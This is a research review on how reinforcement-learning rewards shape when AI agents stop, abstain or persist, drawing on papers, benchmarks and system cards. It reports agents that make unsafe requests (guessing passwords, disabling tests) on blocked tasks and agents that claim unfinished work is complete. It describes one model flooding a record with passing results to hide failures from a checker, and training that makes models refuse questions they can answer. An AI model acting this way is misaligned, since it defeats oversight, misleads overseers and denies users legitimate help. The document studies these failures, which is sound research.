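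Two training runs scored DONE differently but used the same starting model, prompts and random seed, and each lasted 500 updates. In the first, DONE on a wrong image loses 0.5, and DONE on a right image earns only the quality score that the image would get anyway. Let p be the chance that the current image is right. If we ignore how an edit would change the image, stopping loses 0.5(1 − p) on average and editing loses nothing, so stopping does as well as editing only when p = 1.

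The second version added a bonus for DONE on a right image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing a right image. Fan and colleagues put the new break-even point at 0.5. Either change alone could produce that figure. If p is the probability that the image is right, then with only the edit penalty, editing loses 0.5p on average and stopping loses 0.5(1 − p), which are equal at p = 0.5. With only a bonus of 0.5, stopping earns 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p), which is zero, the same as editing, at p = 0.5. Together, a bonus of that size and the edit penalty would lower the break-even point to one third. Fan and colleagues don't give the size of the bonus when they describe the comparison, so the true figure may be below 0.5.

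The model trained with the bonus ended with 116 wrong images and had declared DONE on 112 of them. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% under the first version. Both differences are in the direction the inequality predicts, but the drop in accuracy is small. On a benchmark of 553 prompts, 82% accuracy leaves about 100 failures, so the model trained with the bonus had only about 16 more. Most of the 112 premature stops probably replaced failures of another kind, such as running out of edits. The comparison changed two terms and used a single seed, so it can't show which term mattered or how much the result would vary across seeds.

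The first version may instead stop too late. A run that uses all three edits never declares DONE, so it can't be penalized for a wrong DONE. In one published example, a picture of a clock below a television passes the check after one edit, but the model edits it twice more. In another, the first image correctly shows four giraffes, but the model counts three, asks for one more and ends with a wrong image. Accuracy on prompts for a single object fell from 100% before reinforcement learning to 95% after the full 1,000 updates. Unnecessary edits could explain that drop, though nobody tested this.

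### Payment for not answering

Question answering offers a simpler version of the same choice. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −λ, and "I don't know" 0. A model that is right with probability q earns q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering, so answering pays if

q > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

This is the break-even inequality with no penalty per step. Statisticians call the threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it. With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 82% with λ = 4.5 and 90% with λ = 9.

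With λ = 0, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. The same arithmetic that gives a model no reason to quit also gives it no reason to admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Kalai and colleagues blame right-or-wrong grading for some of the false information that models state confidently. They propose penalising errors, giving abstention partial or zero credit, and telling the model what is at stake.

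Che and colleagues agree that this is the right rule for an agent that calculates its best choice, but they argue that a model trained by gradual updates can learn to refuse everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

### How refusal can take over

Their argument concerns the probability a that the model answers a given question. Let v be the raw score that determines this probability, v₀ its value before training, and m the average reward for answering. Training also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, with strength β. The push on v is then

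a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the reward, and the second from the drift penalty. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both terms become about 250 times weaker.

When a model rarely answers, training provides little information about the reward answering would have earned. The drift penalty also weakens, because it is averaged over the current model's choices, which now almost never include answering. A bonus for varied outputs weakens in the same way. A penalty averaged over the original model's choices would still push the model toward answering, and Che and colleagues show that it would keep the answer rate above a minimum. However, developers normally use the penalty averaged over the current model's choices.

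The fading slows training down without deciding its direction. If each question had its own separate v, every v would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is high wherever answering pays. With a weak drift penalty, the model would then follow Chow's rule almost exactly. Collapse into refusal requires all of the following:

- Answering every question must lose reward on average.
- The questions must share a limited internal signal, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
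- Abstaining must be an action that the model can take during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

One of their simulations uses two kinds of question in equal numbers, which the model gets right 90% and 20% of the time. At λ = 4.5, answering the first kind earns 0.45 on average and answering the second loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the first kind, but answering everything loses about 1.5 per question, so the model learns to answer less before it has learned to tell the two kinds apart. Once it rarely answers either, it gets little information about how they differ. After 10,000 steps, the simulated model answered nothing, even when its internal signal was good enough that the best policy would answer 46.9% of the questions. At λ = 1, answering everything earns 0.1 on average, and the model doesn't stop answering.

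This failure is hard to see in a training log. Refusing scores 0 and answering every question scores less, so the average reward rises as the model stops answering. The model can eventually recover by amplifying the internal signal until it distinguishes easy questions from the rest, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the amplification required.

### Why GRPO changes the threshold

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the developer's choice of λ. Suppose a model answers a question so rarely that a group of 16 runs contains at most one answer. A right answer gets an advantage of +3.87, like any lone success among 16 runs. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −λ and fifteen zeros. The standard deviation grows in proportion to λ, so the wrong answer's advantage is −3.87 whether λ is 1 or 100.

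Every penalty therefore has the same effect as λ = 1, and the threshold moves to 50%. With λ = 4.5, answering a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has an average reward of −0.65, so the model should abstain under the rule. But GRPO's average advantage for answering it is +1.55.

This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, the division changes the size of the push but not its direction. On questions between the 50% and 82% thresholds, GRPO therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. If each question could adjust separately, its answer rate would settle at roughly one answer per group, so the developer's choice of group size would determine the rate.

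Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a four-parameter switch on top of a frozen language model. They used groups of 64 and 256 runs and set λ to 1, 4 and 9. Once answers became rare, the push no longer depended on λ. This began at an answer rate about four times lower for the larger groups, as predicted.

*DAPO*'s filter, which discards groups whose runs all score the same, doesn't help. At an answer rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99% of groups of eight contain only refusals. These groups already had no effect on the update, so replacing them lets the model learn more per step but requires more sampling, and the average effect of each sampled run on the model stays the same.

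### Refusing questions the model can answer

To test the collapse, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the run. They mixed questions that the model usually got right with enough hard ones that answering every question lost reward. The algorithm subtracted a baseline but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion that this division introduces in GRPO couldn't cause a collapse.

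On 500 separate easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000, in all three seeds. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping the drift penalty and the random choices the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds. This is strong evidence that punishment on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the updates from both the reward and the drift penalty were practically zero on a fixed set of questions.

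A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates, although this model initially answered only about half of the questions it could solve. Its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates, then recovered to 1.0 between updates 6,300 and 7,900. The mean answer probability reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it knew. One run can't establish how reliably a larger model recovers, but the late recovery fits the theory.

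### Scoring confidence instead of refusal

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence. The developer decides afterwards how much confidence an answer needs before a user sees it. Training scores the report with the Brier rule,

1 − (Y − c)²

where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 30% of the time, reporting 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, and reporting 0.9 scores 0.43. The best report is the true probability. The model can't switch the report off, so nothing like a(1 − a) fades to zero.

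The Brier rule alone would create a new incentive to quit. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence scores 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness with a weight greater than 1. At a weight of 2, the model that tries averages 1.39, while the one that deliberately fails still scores 1.

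Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way raised coverage, the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold, from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. For both models, a small trained readout read the confidence from the model's internal state. The experiments don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

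The proof for whole sequences assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters and that the choice between them has its own adjustable bias. An ordinary transformer meets neither assumption. The Qwen models are ordinary transformers and still collapsed, but only with a forced choice at the first token. A coding agent, by contrast, can give up in free text after any amount of work.

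Two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, reportedly reduced false answers with the same kind of rule, without refusals spiraling out of control. Che and colleagues point out that both used λ = 1, where GRPO leaves the threshold unchanged, and that answering every question may have earned more reward than abstaining on their training questions. On hard questions, it often earns less. When the benchmark AA-Omniscience launched in 2025 with scores of +1, −1 and 0, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

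### Training a model to give up on puzzles

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report the opposite problem in *Knowing When to Quit*. Their models refused too little, even when a refusal scored better than a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with four, six or eight given numbers. A right answer scored +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the break-even probability of being right was 50%.

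Their full method, CaRL, adds a rewritten copy of every failed run to the training batch. The copy keeps the reasoning but replaces the wrong answer with an apology and a short summary of what the model tried. It scores 0. The table shows results on separate Countdown puzzles. The last column counts refusals and wrong answers as failures:

| Model and training | Correct | Refused | Failures that were wrong answers |
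|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% |
| 8B, correctness only | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99% |
| 8B, refusals score 0 | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 8B, CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7% |
| 14B, before training | 63.3% | 7.9% | 78.6% |
| 14B, correctness only | 56.4% | 2.2% | 95% |
| 14B, refusals score 0 | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23% |
| 14B, CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1% |

The 14-billion-parameter model responded to the reward roughly as expected from the arithmetic, but the smaller model didn't. Guan and colleagues also gave the smaller model 0.5 for each refusal, which raises the break-even probability to 75%. It then refused 0.58% of the puzzles instead of 0.50%. At about 63% accuracy, answering everything earned roughly 0.27 per puzzle, so the model would have scored higher by refusing every time.

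They attribute this to a lack of examples, since a model that never tries refusing can't learn that refusing is rewarded. That could explain why the small model kept answering, but not why training moved it away from refusing in the first place. Before training, it refused 13.9% of the test puzzles, so some groups of 16 runs should have contained refusals unless the training puzzles were very different. The result also conflicts with the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, because the model learned to answer even though answering every puzzle scored worse than refusing every puzzle. One difference is that these models could refuse only after long free-text reasoning.

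Rewriting failures as refusals makes up for the shortage of refusals without changing the threshold set by the original reward. If k of 16 attempts are right, the batch contains k scores of +1 for the correct answers, 16 − k of −1 for the failures and 16 − k of 0 for the rewritten copies. A refusal gets a positive advantage only when the mean is below 0, which happens when k is less than 8. The model therefore learns to refuse the puzzles it fails more than half the time.

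The extra refusals did little to reduce accuracy. On Sudoku, which wasn't in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 46.9% to 46.3% correct while its refusals rose from 10.6% to 36.6%. The larger model lost about 6 points on Sudoku, but it lost 7 when trained for correctness alone, so refusals probably weren't the main cause. Teaching refusal by imitation worked much worse. A version fine-tuned on correct solutions and valid refusals did reasonably well on Countdown but refused 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

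CaRL trains a model more directly to replace a wrong final answer than to stop early, because each rewritten run keeps all the reasoning that led to the failure. On the hardest Countdown puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model still averaged 6,156 tokens, compared with 7,042 when trained on the reward alone. On AIME 2024, which was also outside the training data, responses became 16% shorter and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.6%.

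### Stopping a run from outside

In another paper with the same main title, *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave the language model's own behaviour unchanged. They train a small network that uses the model's internal state after every token to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be right. The training data are completed runs, with every position labelled with the run's final result. The system ends a run when the estimate drops below a chosen number r, which represents what abstaining is worth. Abstaining may be worth something because, for instance, a person or a stronger model then takes over.

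This puts the break-even rule into practice at every token. It also avoids the collapse into refusal, since the model never trains on abstaining.

They tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, and set the threshold so that the system abandoned 90% of runs:

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy on the 10% it finished | Best other method at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
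| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

With the other methods, the system decided whether to abandon a run before the model began or at one fixed position. Waiting to see how a run develops clearly helps separate good runs from bad ones. It saves 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding in advance when the system abandons a tenth of runs, and 92% to 95% as many when it abandons nine-tenths.

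At this setting, accuracy is high on finished runs, but the models abandon 90% of runs. Phi-3 gives about 6 right answers per 100 problems, compared with 16 if it never abstains, and Qwen gives 9 instead of 43. If each abstention is worth r right answers, this setting scores higher than never abstaining only if r is above about 0.11 for Phi-3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

Davidov and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates, their rule never does worse on average than letting every run finish. The rule can still stop a run too soon because, like the break-even inequality, it leaves out the option of continuing for a while and quitting later. They acknowledge that a check at a later fixed position can do better than their rule if a run that looks hopeless sometimes recovers.

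## Whether trained agents stop too early or too late

Most of the training experiments so far used small models and rewards that the researchers chose. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train commercial agents, but outsiders can run the finished agents and record where they stop. If training rewarded an agent for quitting, the agent should drop hopeless tasks quickly and leave long ones unfinished. Current agents often leave long tasks unfinished, but many also keep working on tasks they can't complete.

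### Continuing when the task is blocked

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what coding agents do when a repair becomes impossible. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and disrupts each in up to twelve ways. Six of these disruptions prevent the agent from making progress without outside help, for instance by denying it permission to change the source code. Agents had 80 steps per run and could end a run at any time by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

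For each fault, a fixed rule determines the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence to recognise it. When the source code is locked, for example, the agent has enough evidence once an edit is refused and it then checks who owns the files. In the conditions that needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with an extra tool for handing the task to a person, and an instruction to use it for faults the agent couldn't fix. With and without the tool, eight models produced 19,371 runs in total. The table shows what agents did once they had the evidence:

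| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. All those the researchers detected in these conditions came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

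Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. This fits the fact that quitting and trying earn the same reward on impossible tasks, so a habit of persisting learned on solvable tasks can carry over. But they didn't train any models, and their results show that reward isn't the only influence. The same models stopped much sooner with the tool, although they could already end a run honestly without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction that came with it.

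The models also varied widely around the average. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never reached the limit, and two Qwen3-Coder models reached it in under 1% of runs. The tool lowered the share of runs that reached the limit by 73.3 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 64.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both still reached it in at least 12% of runs with the tool, so without it, Kimi must have reached it in more than 85% of runs and Haiku in more than 75%.

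Making it easier to stop also caused some premature stops. In one of the temporary faults, the system rejects two calls and then recovers. In ten runs with the tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the model handed over the task without writing any code, even though a retry would have worked. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

### Continuing when the task is solved

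An agent can also continue after it has solved the task. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of a run and later tested each version with the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw. If the run ends at step S and the code first passes at step F, then

termination lag = S − F

normalised termination lag = (S − F) ÷ S

For example, a run that first passes at step 10 and ends at step 25 has a termination lag of 15 steps, or 60% of the run. The table gives medians for successful runs on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. SWE-bench Verified uses Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages.

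| Model and benchmark | Steps after the first correct code | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 | 36% |

Agents spent 48% to 63% of these steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% reading and searching the code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

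These figures measure how much work a perfect stopping rule could save, but an agent that can't see the official tests has no such rule. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, but most runs never reached one. Across all runs, the first edit was correct about 36% of the time and the final submission 43.8% of the time. For Laguna-XS.2, the figures are about 41% and 56%. An agent that always submitted its first edit would therefore solve fewer tasks.

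An outcome-only reward doesn't favour brevity, so one would expect long termination lags. A strong length penalty should shorten them, but Cim and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no versions of the same model trained with and without one.

### Recognising that a run will fail

Ordinary failure is harder to recognise than the impasses in ImpasseBench, where the error messages show the reason to stop. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models. They then showed each model its own runs up to each turn and asked it to estimate how much more of its budget it would need, or to declare the task impossible.

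Each model's score combines the share of its "impossible" declarations that are right (P) and the share of doomed situations that it declares impossible (R). The score is 2PR ÷ (P + R), so a model with P = 60% and R = 40% gets 48%. On SWE-bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.8% and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 21.2%. On a search task, four of the five models scored below 6%.

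The models' estimates of whether they could finish the task were too optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings of failure came in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the warnings would have been useful. A rule that ended runs when the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose half of 100 equally long runs fail. At the worst end of both ranges, the rule would save the tokens of 14 full runs and lose about four successes. Spending those tokens on 14 similar tasks would bring about seven successes, more than the rule lost.

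Lin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones. Imitating labelled examples raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only calibration. If so, some agents may persist because nobody trained them to notice failure, regardless of how quitting affects their reward.

An agent that recognises failure may not act on it, and the models in *BAGEN* made their judgements outside the run. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that rated a source's results as useless and then queried it again. Some small models, when told their budget, answered at their last allowed action, whether they had 8 actions or 16. The extra searches did not make them more successful.

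However, persistence is often reasonable. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents. They trained several predictors to judge from the first 20,000 tokens which attempts at the same task would succeed, but the predictors did no better than chance. They also simulated abandoning runs that looked bad and starting again with the remaining tokens. In 216 of the 224 settings they tried, letting every run continue instead solved more tasks at a lower average cost.

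Together, these results support stopping when an agent meets a visible barrier or has used most of its budget without success, but not merely because a run has started badly.

### Stopping with work left

Developers themselves have reported early stopping. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 calls it "laziness" when agents stop too soon, give incomplete answers or cut corners. As models became more capable, their training runs more often filled the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic therefore told Haiku 4.5 during training exactly how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up near the limit and to keep working when the limit was far away. Anthropic says that this and other measures limited laziness, but gives no rates.

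Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of the models that most often reached the step limit in ImpasseBench. Training against laziness may have made it worse at giving up on impossible tasks. Testing this would require a version of the model without that training, which outsiders don't have.

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes both problems. Pilot users complained that the model hesitated, stopped early and asked unnecessary questions. Some reported that it told them to go to bed. Anthropic's review of training runs also found that the model retried failed actions many times.

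In one internal run, a second model checked the record of the work to keep Opus 4.8 from finishing while tests were failing. Opus 4.8 judged that some of the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then filled the record with passing results to push the failures out of the part the checker could see. This is a single case, but it shows that a model can try to get around a check meant to keep it from stopping early.

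The card gives a measured rate only for a related behaviour. Anthropic wrote small, misleading programs and asked models to work out a setting's final value, which required tracing it through several files. Opus 4.7 took shortcuts and answered incorrectly 25% of the time, while Opus 4.8 made no errors. Anthropic calls such tests relatively simple and notes that they are much shorter than the work in which these failures are most likely.

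Benchmarks with long tasks measure this more directly. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 855 runs and ended 746 of them (87%) by submitting a final answer. On the longest tasks, 83.0% of its measured failed submissions had completed less than a quarter of the task's smaller goals with more than half the allowance left, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 11 of 81 required pages and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls.

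*BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, allows 150 actions per run. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped before the limit in all 87 of its incomplete runs. Two other models, Inkling and Muse Spark 1.2, used all 150 actions in 54% and 33% of their runs. Agents often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. Cases were incomplete mainly because agents didn't find the route to a solution, so some agents may have stopped because they saw nothing else to try.

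Other benchmarks show fewer early stops. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents get 90 minutes for each task. They ran out of time in 79% of unresolved runs and stopped on their own in 19%. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs used up their budget of 5 million tokens, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its task complete early.

### How both can hold

Researchers use different standards to judge whether an agent stops early or late. Chen and colleagues count from when the agent has evidence of a barrier, and Cim and colleagues count from when the code first passes. In the long-task benchmarks, a stop is early if any required work remains. An agent that spends twenty steps rechecking the first part of a task and then submits without starting the rest has therefore stopped late on that part and early on the whole task.

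The limits also differ greatly. The GPT-5.6 Sol run that left 70 pages unfinished had made 172 tool calls, more than twice the number of steps ImpasseBench allows per run. An agent that tended to work for about 100 steps on any task would reach the limit in ImpasseBench and stop far too early in *SkillHorizon*. Training under a fixed turn cap could produce this habit, and so could imitating work sessions of about that length.

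Another possibility is that agents continue until some check passes. On a blocked task, no check passes, so the agent uses up its budget. On a long task, a test that covers only part of the work may pass early, and the agent submits, as in Fu's account of agents that stop at the check they expect. The long termination lags don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, since agents often kept checking for many steps after their code was correct. They may have needed several passing checks, or their own tests may have failed on correct code.

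Neither explanation covers every model. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped early in *SkillHorizon* and never reached the step limit in ImpasseBench, so it may be quicker to stop than the others. The Gemini Flash models seem more likely to stop too early on some tasks and too late on others, because version 3.5 often used all its steps on blocked tasks while versions 3.7 and 3.8 stopped early on long ones. But training may have changed between these versions.

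Different models can also make opposite mistakes on the same tasks. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents that act in a simulated physical environment and must report when they have finished. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 reported completion in over 85% of the episodes where they hadn't achieved the goal. InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B failed to report completion in over 40% of the episodes where they had achieved the goal.

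### What stopping can reveal about reward

Different rewards can produce the same stopping behaviour. Suppose an agent gives up whenever its chance of success is below one in three. If success scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0, adding any one of these would make this the best policy: a penalty of 1/3 for the remaining work, partial credit of 1/3 that the agent loses if it continues and fails, or a score of −0.5 for trying and failing. A model that had learned from people who give up at the same point would also behave this way.

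Varying the tasks helps somewhat, because the threshold rises with the amount of work left under a per-token penalty but stays at one in three under the other two rewards. But researchers would have to estimate the agent's chance of success in each situation, and the agent may misjudge that chance, as the models in *BAGEN* did.

On ImpasseBench, once only outside help can restore progress, the chance of success is practically zero, so any length penalty applied to every run would favour stopping immediately. Yet Kimi K2.5 continued to the limit in most runs. Its training may have had no such penalty, or one too weak to matter. The model's estimate of its chances may also have been wrong, or its training may never have included such faults.

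The software around the model can matter as much as its training. On 50 finance tasks in *SkillHorizon*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the benchmark's standard setup and 84% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Failed runs that ended with the agent's own final answer fell from 38 to 8. The model's training was the same in both setups, so the first result alone doesn't show that OpenAI's training rewards the model for quitting.

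Agents may also stop early because they imitate humans. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers suspect that models trained on human data misjudge how much they can do in an hour. They also cite a note on the leaderboard for another benchmark, PostTrainBench, that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

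In one run described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the model qwen3.7-max stopped early, apparently out of a habit carried over from chat. It had to carry out a whole research project, but after four turns and about 65 seconds it had written a hypothesis and run no experiment. It then wrote that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. In a chat, a person would normally reply, but here nobody did, and the run scored 0.

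### A comparison that would separate the causes

To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to control the training and compare different rewards, which the AppWorld experiment on giving up didn't do. They could start with one pretrained model, train copies of it by imitation and measure how often each copy quits. They would then apply reinforcement learning to the copies with the same tasks and number of runs, changing one thing at a time:

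| What differs between copies | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|
| Short or long work sessions in the imitation data | The copies already differ before reinforcement learning |
| A length penalty on every run, or none | The penalised copy quits more, especially when much work remains and success is unlikely |
| A low or high cap during training | Each copy tends to stop at its own length, whatever limit it gets in the test |
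| A quick or thorough grader | The copy with the quick grader stops sooner after its own tests pass |
| Information about remaining context, or none | The informed copy works longer when the limit is far away |

The tasks should include long solvable ones, ones blocked by a visible barrier, and short ones with hidden tests. Without the blocked tasks, a copy of the model that never stops would look ideal. Every copy should also run in the same software, because changing the software alone can change how often an agent stops.

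The researchers could test whether an agent stopped too early by telling it to continue and grading the result again. If 100 runs stop with the task unfinished and 30 of them succeed after this message, at least those 30 stopped too early. They should also send the message after correct submissions, because otherwise it would reveal that the work was wrong.

Each version would also need several training runs with different random seeds, because even a thousand test runs that measure one trained model precisely can't show whether a second training run with the same reward would produce the same habit.
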